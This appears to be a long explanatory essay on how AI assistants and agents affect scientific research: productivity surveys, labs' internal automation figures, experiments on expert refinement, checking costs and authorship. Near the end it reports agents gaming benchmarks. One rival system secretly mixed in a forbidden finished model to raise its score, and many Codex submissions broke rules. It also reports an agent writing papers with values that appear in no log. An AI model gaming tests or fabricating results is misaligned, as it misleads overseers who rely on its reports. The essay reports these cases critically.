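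Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* draws on Karl Popper's idea that science advances by conjecture and refutation. It argues that AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce, while refutation still needs laboratories and institutions. Gary Peltz had also picked two drugs for the liver-scarring experiments at Stanford, based on decades of experience. Neither worked, and nobody could have known that without testing them on liver tissue. Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside London's Francis Crick Institute, though it accepts that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster.

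Even in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

The backlog figures are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. A backlog of hypotheses can also grow because a grant ended or a technician left, and a quarter of the scientists said their backlog had shrunk. Google DeepMind itself says most scientists never lacked ideas, which suggests that testing often limited research before AI arrived.

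Whether a longer queue of hypotheses is a loss depends on their quality. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine this, though he suspects that many of the hypotheses are worth considering. A laboratory that can test six ideas should do better choosing from ten than from five, provided that somebody can tell which are best. That is hard to do, since experts' excitement about an idea in Si and colleagues' experiment was a poor predictor of how the project turned out. Codreanu hopes that AI can help rank the ideas.

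About half of the surveyed scientists also said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, although most reported broader agendas and more ambition. Ideas that are easy to check appeal to anyone with a long queue, so the bottleneck may push people towards cautious questions.

### Why self-reported savings may mislead

A scientist who reports saving seven hours in a week is comparing that week with a guess about how long the same work would have taken without AI. The scientist can easily remember that a script took ten minutes instead of an afternoon but forget the hour spent two days later finding the mistake in it. Some of the work would never have been done without AI, because the scientist could not have written the program, so the time counted as saved would not have been spent anyway.

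Checking also reduces the time saved. A scientist who saves the average seven hours but spends a quarter of that time checking saves about five and a quarter hours overall, unless the reported figure already excludes checking. The scientists came from online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may have been overrepresented.

A second survey has similar weaknesses. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a plan that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, 251 of whom answered survey questions about it. *科学家拿AI干什么* (智东西, 2026), on a Chinese technology site, reports that respondents estimated they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at equal quality. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), they thought that without it coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. About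 45% said that having to check or correct the answers made the answers less valuable. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the gains, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse.

The two surveys are compatible if the factor of 1.9 applies only to tasks done with AI. Someone who spends just under eight hours a week on such tasks would then save seven hours, because the same work would otherwise have taken nearly 15. Both figures could still be inaccurate, since both samples could be biased in the same direction.

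The most quoted result from the second survey is that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and then guessed when it would arrive with AI, so the result is based on guesses rather than measured speed.

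Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show how much faster science moves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would need a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it saw among its staff, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. Under Amdahl's formula, a 40-fold speed-up doubles the overall pace if it applies to 51% of the work, and a fivefold speed-up does so if it applies to 62.5%. Both sides have more complicated models in mind, but the example shows how a modest disagreement about the share of work that AI can speed up becomes an eightfold disagreement about the gain required.

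### What AI companies record about their own researchers

AI companies can observe their own staff at work, so they don't have to rely on what people remember. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a target it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a more independent system, an automated researcher, by March 2028.

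By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the ratio as days of "research output", but OpenAI counted only how long the agents ran. Since 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours, slightly more than one agent per person running around the clock would produce the same ratio, whether or not it achieved anything.

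OpenAI also used a list of research activities from the institute Epoch AI to categorize the text that its coding agents produced. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Counting words probably understates the agents' part in decisions, because writing a program takes thousands of words and advising somebody to abandon a project may take one sentence.

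Changes in behaviour are more convincing. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and as far as the company knows they have not moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting after attendance fell. Researchers who no longer ask colleagues for help presumably find the agents good enough, at least for fixing experimental software.

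In the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't show that the agent would have failed if left alone, since a researcher may interrupt simply because the plan has changed. OpenAI says that the need for steering grows with complexity, so agents probably need more of it on tasks that take days.

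A program judged the outcomes behind these success figures, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figures therefore overrepresent work with a clear result, which is the kind agents do best.

Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research Claude leads. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three indicators of progress, along with the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the result.

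1. Anthropic sampled internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 model-development tasks.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model graded each on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

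By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none.

Part of the jump may come from the scale. If many kinds of work were just below the threshold between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all above it. The grader is also a version of the system whose contribution it graded, and AI judges have favoured AI-written research plans in other studies. Grading a work log is a different task, but having people check a sample would make the 26% easier to trust.

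*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The study included performance data, staffing records and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The estimate rests largely on tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

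All of these companies have a stake in the numbers. Most of the Codreanu team work for Google, and three OpenAI employees or contractors wrote the ChatGPT study. A high figure helps to sell assistants and supports the case for regulating or slowing AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both made in public. But the companies did publish the growing backlog, the time spent checking and the frequent interventions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company.

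Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports how six models performed in November 2026 on tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. A model can therefore do a large share of a company's tasks under supervision and still fall short of what an employer would accept from a person.

### What people delegate and what they keep

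Records of use can show that people find an assistant worth using for a task. Liao and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT, without reading them. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%. About two thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. In 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific problem; in 36%, they asked for improvements to an existing idea; and in 23%, they asked ChatGPT to propose the question.

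Scientists often let ChatGPT suggest what to investigate when they were exploring, but usually supplied the question or idea themselves when developing a specific study. AI therefore had a larger role in choosing questions than it did with systems from 2025 and earlier, though scientists who ask for suggestions need not follow them. Bao and colleagues studied the choice of questions further by having 6,749 authors rate hypotheses in their own fields.

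Scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, asking it to clarify, check or revise something. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. The lack of a follow-up doesn't show that the answer was right. The scientist may have checked it in a paper or at the bench, corrected it by hand, given up on it, or believed it without checking, and none of these would appear in the chat.

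Heavy use of AI is weak evidence of quality. For example, more than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review and AI has a poor record of judging open-ended research.

Light use of an assistant for a task is also poor evidence that the assistant can't do it. People may do a task themselves because the assistant does it badly, but also because they will have to answer for the result, a rule forbids delegation, or they enjoy the work. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But in TasteVal, which supplies the problem and the score, a leading model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. Researchers may therefore be making some decisions themselves that a model could make well.

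The work people keep for themselves can also change quickly. If Anthropic's grading is even roughly right, its staff gave Claude the lead in August on work they were still leading in February. Records like these show when the division of work between people and AI changed, but not why. Liao says an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers and how much influence they have. Answering it would require following ideas beyond the chat.

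## What human experts add

Records of use show which decisions scientists keep for themselves, but not whether the work is better for it. To find out, somebody has to do the same work with and without the expert and compare the results. If Q is the quality of the finished work, a study can measure any of these quantities:

$$\text{refinement gain} = Q_{\text{both}} - Q_{\text{AI}}$$

$$\text{assistance gain} = Q_{\text{both}} - Q_{\text{person}}$$

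$$\text{synergy} = Q_{\text{both}} - \max(Q_{\text{AI}},\ Q_{\text{person}})$$

To test whether an expert has to finish the work, a study must measure the refinement gain, which is how much a person using AI outperforms the AI alone. Many studies report only the assistance gain, which is how much a person using AI outperforms the same person without it. This gain can be large even when the refinement gain is negative. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions, yet the models alone often did better still. An expert might have done better than those novices, but a study must also test the AI alone to determine whether the expert improves on its work.

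Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study people and agents as pairs. They report that earlier experiments rarely found synergy, and suspect this is partly because trials with people are expensive and the field rewards work on autonomy.

### Student teams with and without AI

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 teams of university students, 18 working with AI and 17 without. Each team wrote a one-page research proposal on a set question in language technology or machine learning, then revised it a week later. Human reviewers scored the overall quality of both versions, 70 proposals in all, from 1 to 5.

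| | First version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI | 3.39 | 3.52 | +0.13 |
| Teams without AI | 3.29 | 3.53 | +0.24 |

Across both versions, the teams with AI scored 0.04 points higher (95% interval −0.31 to 0.40). Revision raised scores by 0.18 points on average (0.07 to 0.30), and the gains did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The evidence on AI is weak, so these results don't show that AI has no effect. The interval for AI's effect is wide enough to include one about twice as large as the gain from revision, in either direction. Teams with and without AI answered the same question in only one of the 20 cases. One question required a model to predict house prices and another was about how an AI system could come up with novel research ideas, so some of the difference between groups, or the lack of one, may come from the questions. The evidence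 on revision is stronger because it comes from comparing each team with itself.

Chen and colleagues' surveys identified 19 people in the teams with AI and 31 in the teams without it. Many of the AI teams were therefore probably one student working with a model, while most of the others were pairs. If so, the near-tie suggests that AI helped about as much as a second student would have.

The study is poor evidence on whether AI output needs an expert, since no proposal came from AI alone and the participants were students. Academic level was not a good guide to quality, as reviewers ranked undergraduates' proposals above graduate students' where both groups had answered the same questions.

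### Seven schedules of expert advice

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from expert refinement directly by keeping the AI the same and varying the expert's input. Their system takes an idea through 23 stages, from planning and a literature search to a finished paper. They ran it on 10 machine-learning topics under seven schedules of advice, which came from a script rather than a live expert.

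| Schedule | When the advice arrived | Valid runs, out of 10 | Average score of valid runs (1 to 10) | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
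| CoPilot | All six points listed above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | The boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage, mostly as plain approvals | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that advice at a few important moments works better than either no advice or constant supervision. They report acceptance rates of 87.5% for CoPilot and 25% for Full-Auto, but these rates exclude failed runs. Counting those runs, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers from ten topics and Full-Auto produced two. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

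The Step-by-Step schedule gives another reason to doubt the conclusion. It included the same advice as CoPilot at the same six points and added approvals elsewhere, yet its papers scored two points lower. Liu and colleagues say the approvals added noise, but an approval contains almost no information, so it is hard to see why it would make a paper so much worse. Each schedule had only one run per topic, and a system like this can go wrong early by bad luck, so differences of a point or two between schedules may be due to chance.

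Rerunning the system can also provide some of the benefit of advice. In another test, Liu and colleagues ran it three times per topic without advice and kept the best result. The average score was 5.62, higher than every schedule except CoPilot. Picking the best of three inflates a score, but a run costs only $3 to $15, less than an expert's afternoon.

#### One topic in detail

Liu and colleagues describe one example at length, a study of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will predict new data by repeatedly holding some data back. The system had to compare eight versions of the method on small samples. Without advice, it wrote a complete paper reporting exactly zero bias for all eight. The software had warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued. The zeros passed the check for invented numbers because they were real measurements, but they could not be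 used to compare the versions.

With expert advice, the system first had to confirm that the versions would produce different results, that the slowest one would fit the time limit, and that the logs would support every claim in the paper. It then compared nine procedures and found differences between them. The expert's contribution here resembles choosing a temperature at which the enzyme in the trehalose example loses about half its activity, because in both cases somebody has to make sure the experiment can show a difference.

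The paper written with advice scored 8.0 and the one without scored 4.0. These scores cover only one topic and came from the system's own automatic quality check near the end of the process. The script also gave advice at that stage, so the scores were not independent of the help. The content of the two papers is better evidence, since a reader can see that the one written without advice has no usable result.

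The half-schedules suggest why the timing of advice matters. Early advice made designs practical, in one case by cutting 240 experimental conditions to 60, but it did not stop the system from overclaiming later. Late advice could correct claims but could not supply missing data. Of the 13 runs that failed across all the schedules, 11 stopped when the system was about to draft the paper, mostly because there were no usable measurements.

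### One hint in the middle of a run

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that trains a small language model to do better on a given test, here the 30 problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition. When the best score stood at 23.33%, a human expert read the results so far and suggested a direction for the next experiments. The score rose to 26.67% within 1.65 hours. The original run, without the hint, stayed at 23.33% until its 12 hours ran out.

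That is a rise from seven correct answers to eight on a 30-problem test. If every problem is equally hard, a model whose true success rate stayed at seven in 30 would get eight or more right about 40% of the time. Du and colleagues report only one guided continuation and one unguided run, so the hint may have had no effect.

The AI reviewer in the same system seemed to have a larger effect. It compares evidence from different experiments and recommends what to try next, which is roughly what the expert did. When Du and colleagues removed it, the score on the mathematics test fell from seven correct answers to four, and the average over seven tests fell from 54.49 to 44.67. The mathematics scores are as noisy as before, but the drop in the average is stronger evidence of an effect. If this holds elsewhere, some of what an expert adds is a second opinion that another model could give.

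### AI as the critic

In the largest experiment, scientists refined their papers using criticism from AI. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv, an online archive, in the first half of 2024 and not yet revised. They randomly chose about half of the preprints and emailed their authors a link to an AI-written review, with suggested titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

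Over the next month, the papers with AI feedback averaged 0.044 revisions and the others 0.039. Wang and colleagues correctly describe this as a 12.55% increase, but it amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback may have been larger. Authors who received no feedback also received no email, and the email itself might have prompted some revisions by reminding authors of their papers.

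The effect was significant for authors outside English-speaking countries, early-career authors, authors with fewer citations, and papers with short reference lists, but not for their counterparts. This fits the idea that feedback helps most where criticism from colleagues is scarce, although a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another does not prove that the groups differ.

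In Wang and colleagues' study, authors who received feedback made slightly more changes of substance, but the difference was only suggestive. The researchers did not measure whether the revised papers were better. The models that wrote the reviews date from 2024, so current ones might give better advice.

### The tasks people expect experts to do

Most developers who call their systems assistants leave certain tasks to people. Liu and colleagues recommend that AutoResearchClaw handle routine execution and checking, while people stay responsible for choosing problems, interpreting results, making the final claims and deciding whether to submit. The University of Florida researchers whose 2025 trial Alsup described also treated AI output as a starting point. They helped the tools as little as possible, so their trial could reveal faults but not how much an expert would have fixed.

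| Task | What the expert does | What already does part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Decides which problem deserves months of work | Agents that pick their own question within a broad area |
| Reject weak ideas | Drops a plan before it uses up money or samples | AI reviewers, as in RSI-Master |
| Supply missing quantities and controls | Sets the doses, sample sizes and comparisons | Systems that take them from a published protocol |
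| Run or supervise the work | Does the bench work, notices odd results, stops a failing run | Robots for some procedures, and software that repairs failed code |
| Check claims against raw data | Opens the logs and recalculates the numbers | Programs that match each number in a draft to a logged result |
| Answer for the result | Replies to critics, and corrects or withdraws the paper | Nothing |

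Few systems let an expert do all this easily. Of the 19 systems Emami and colleagues classified, seven mainly let a person set the goal and judge the finished product. Only four let people interrupt the work at any point. With Co-Scientist and Robin, people supplied the question and did the bench work but had a smaller role in the steps between.

The expert also cannot rely on the agent to ask for help. Emami and colleagues let an agent running on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, ask its user questions and encouraged it to do so. It asked one question over ten complete research tasks. When the instructions forced it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, most of them requests to judge its work, and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Every question was answered by an automatic message telling the agent to continue, so the drop shows the effect of interruptions and not the value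 of an expert's answers. The agent's failure to ask in ordinary use is more worrying, because it tended to guess when something it needed was missing, and the expert has to notice this without being alerted.

An expert who spots a model's mistakes can make a large difference. Emami and colleagues describe a specialist in the theory of computing who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem they hadn't had time to write up themselves. Over eight prompts, the model planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs. The specialist noticed that the model had missed relevant earlier work and that one step of the argument had a false assumption. Someone without that training could have ended up with a polished paper that contained a wrong proof.

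Checking the raw record matters most when an agent is trying to raise a score. In Du and colleagues' tests, one rival system was supposed to train a model to answer medical questions, but instead it mixed in 20% of the developer's own finished model, which the rules forbade, and its score rose. They used an AI auditor to find such violations, and human experts rechecked every case it flagged. This rechecking removes false alarms, but it can't find violations the auditor missed.

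Restricting what the agents could do also helped. When Codex had to work through software that limited its actions, the share of its submissions that broke the rules fell from 32.9% to 10.5%. A person designed those limits, so they are also an expert contribution, but the work doesn't have to be repeated for every project.

### Who answers for the result

Somebody would have to answer for a paper even if experts could no longer improve it. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that this has to be a person. In their account, people are morally responsible for something only if they caused it, are capable of moral choice, and had a duty in the matter. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop meets only the first condition, so the blame goes to the parent who should have been watching. Resnik and colleagues place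 AI agents in the child's position and conclude that agents cannot be authors, and that scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions about it.

An agent may do so much of the research that no person has contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues argue that people should then contribute more, preferably from the start. If they join late, they could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. An audit is useful if it can find errors, but as models improve, requiring human work for authorship could lead people to do work that serves no other purpose. A person could also accept responsibility for a result without having produced it, as the head of a laboratory often does.

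Medical education journals already require authors to say whether they used AI and to take responsibility for everything it produced, though their policies vary in detail, according to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026), written for the publisher JMIR, also states that using AI does not transfer responsibility to it. Journals are still adjusting the details of their policies, and PLOS Medicine (2026) published an update in December.

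Not everyone complies. In a 2025 *Nature* survey, 17% of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it.

#### A record of the choices

A disclosure usually names a tool and a purpose, such as "we used ChatGPT to edit the text", which does not let a reader check anything. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* analysed preprints and found that disclosure is becoming more common, but that papers with a disclosure are not reliably more likely to share their code or data. A review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models, described in the UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, found that authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested and which of these they had accepted, changed or rejected.

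To remedy this, Trattner (2026) proposes in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December) that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices AI shaped, so that other people can check those choices. Trattner's reason is that AI now helps researchers decide what to study. For the enzyme experiment, researchers could record that the assistant proposed three tubes per group and the biochemist chose nine.

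Some proposals are more demanding. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes a record of the task, the model, the type of input, the prompts or their category, how the researcher handled the output, and how a person verified it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure.

The main objection to mandatory prompt disclosure is that the paperwork discourages honesty. A writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that collecting, redacting and organising them could take many hours, so some otherwise honest authors would find it easier not to mention AI at all. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) similarly warns that heavy reporting rules have reduced transparency, and recommends that publishers focus on holding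 authors accountable.

The objection is strong against publishing every prompt but much weaker against Trattner's short record, because a study contains far fewer decisions than prompts. A record made at the time is also more reliable than one put together for submission, because people forget which ideas were theirs. The record would still depend on honesty, since an author who hides AI use could also leave out decisions.

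Records of the suggestions that scientists reject would also help to measure the refinement gain. Researchers could test a sample of those suggestions and see how often the scientists were right to reject them. At present nobody knows how many good ideas experts reject.

### Errors that experts miss

Errors in AI text can be hard for experts to notice because the writing has few of the usual signs of misunderstanding. A student who misunderstands a method tends to write about it awkwardly, but a model can describe a nonexistent result fluently.

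Invented references are the clearest case. Emami and colleagues cite a check of NeurIPS 2025 papers that confirmed 100 of them in 51 accepted papers. Organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers for the same fault. All of these papers had passed peer review, and their authors were responsible for the text.

Invented measurements are harder to spot. When Liu and colleagues turned off AutoResearchClaw's check on numbers, five out of ten papers were acceptable instead of three. But when they compared those five with the experimental logs by hand, three contained values that appeared in no log. They caught the fabrication because they had the logs, and an expert who reads only the manuscript would be much less likely to notice it.

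An expert check can mean reading the text, looking up its sources or rerunning the analysis. Only rerunning the analysis would reliably have exposed the invented values.

### What checking costs

Thorough checking takes time, and it may take more than the AI saved. Suppose that a task would take an expert T minutes without AI. With AI, it takes P minutes to write the request and C minutes to check the answer. A share q of the answers are wrong. The check misses a share m of those, and each miss later costs L minutes. When the check does find an error, the expert does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is then

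$$P + C + q(1-m)\,T + q\,m\,L$$

An analysis script might take an expert an hour to write by hand. If asking an AI for it takes 5 minutes, checking it takes 20, and the check catches every error, then redoing the three in ten scripts that are wrong adds an average of 18 minutes. The expected total is 43 minutes, which saves 17. If the check takes 40 minutes, the expected total is 63 minutes, three more than writing the script by hand.

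Now suppose that the 20-minute check misses one error in ten, and that each missed error wastes 40 hours at the bench. The expected time lost to missed errors is 0.3 × 0.1 × 2,400 = 72 minutes, which is more than the hour the expert would have taken to write the script. The expert also makes mistakes, so a fair comparison would count the time lost to those too. Even so, AI can save time on a draft that the author will reread anyway but lose time on a dose calculation.

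Survey answers, such as those that Codreanu and colleagues collected, suggest that refining AI output often takes substantial effort, but less than the AI saves. Chen and colleagues asked the students who worked with AI what they had expected and what had happened. On average, refining the output took less effort than they had expected, but AI also sped up their work less than expected. The group had only 19 people, and not all of them answered both questionnaires.

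Authors can also leave the checking to referees. Kretschmer's essay belongs to a series on mathematical publishing whose editors observe that AI makes papers easy to produce while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. An author who skips the check saves C minutes, and several referees may then each spend longer than that looking for the error. A scientist's own estimate of time saved doesn't include the referees' time.

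Where a computer can do the checking, C and m both fall close to zero. For example, nobody has to read a computer-verified formal proof to know that it is valid. But an expert still has to look at cell images to check an interpretation of them.

### Newcomers and the loss of skill

People learn to recognise a bad control or an implausible number by doing research, including the dull parts that AI assistants now take over. If researchers rely on assistants from the start of their careers, fewer of them may learn to correct the assistants' mistakes. Established experts could also lose skills they no longer use.

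The evidence for this is thin and mostly comes from outside the laboratory. Emami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, who found that dependence on AI coding assistants reduces conceptual understanding, and a 2025 study by Gerlich, who found that younger users are more likely to let AI do their thinking. Neither study followed young scientists long enough to see whether their later research suffered. Statistical software offers some reassurance, since it replaced most calculation by hand and the field of statistics survived. But its users still had to choose which test to run, and an AI assistant will make that choice for them.

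Newcomers also have the most to gain from AI feedback. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the clearest response came from authors early in their careers and authors outside English-speaking countries, who may have few senior colleagues to ask. Whether newcomers learn from the feedback probably depends on how they use it. A student learns more by working out why the reviewer wants an extra control than by pasting the request into another model.

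In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices often acted on bad advice because they could not tell it from good advice. Requiring a human to approve every step gives little protection if that person cannot judge the advice.

A graduate programme could measure the loss of skill by randomly assigning new students to do their first year's analyses with or without AI, then testing them all without it on data with planted errors. The effects may take years to appear, so the tools in such a trial would be out of date before it ended.

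### When correction starts to do harm

An expert who overrules an assistant is sometimes wrong, and this matters more as the assistant improves. Let a be the share of decisions that the AI gets right alone. Suppose that the expert corrects a share f of its wrong decisions and spoils a share s of its right ones. The refinement gain is

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

which is positive only while a is below f/(f + s). The table uses an expert who corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils one right decision in 20.

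| AI alone: right decisions per 100 | Errors the expert corrects | Right decisions the expert spoils | Right decisions after the expert's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 92.75 |

The same expert greatly improves the results of a poor assistant but slightly worsens those of a very good one, with the switch at an accuracy of about 91%. With real experts, the share of errors they fix (f) and the share of correct answers they spoil (s) would change with the assistant. A better model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which lowers f, while an expert who learns to trust the model will overrule it less often, which lowers s.

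Some tasks may already be near that point. An expert who overruled Claude Opus 5.5's choice of experiments on TasteVal would often have slowed the search, although Jaffe and Sherburn did not test a model and an expert together. Nobody has yet compared how a leading model of late 2026 does on open-ended research with and without a live expert's supervision, which is the evidence most needed for the third claim.

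Experts should remain useful longest where they have information that the model lacks. A laboratory head may remember that a cell line behaved strangely last spring, that a rival group quietly gave up on the same idea, or that an enzyme varies by ten percentage points from tube to tube. The assistant can use this information too once somebody writes it down.
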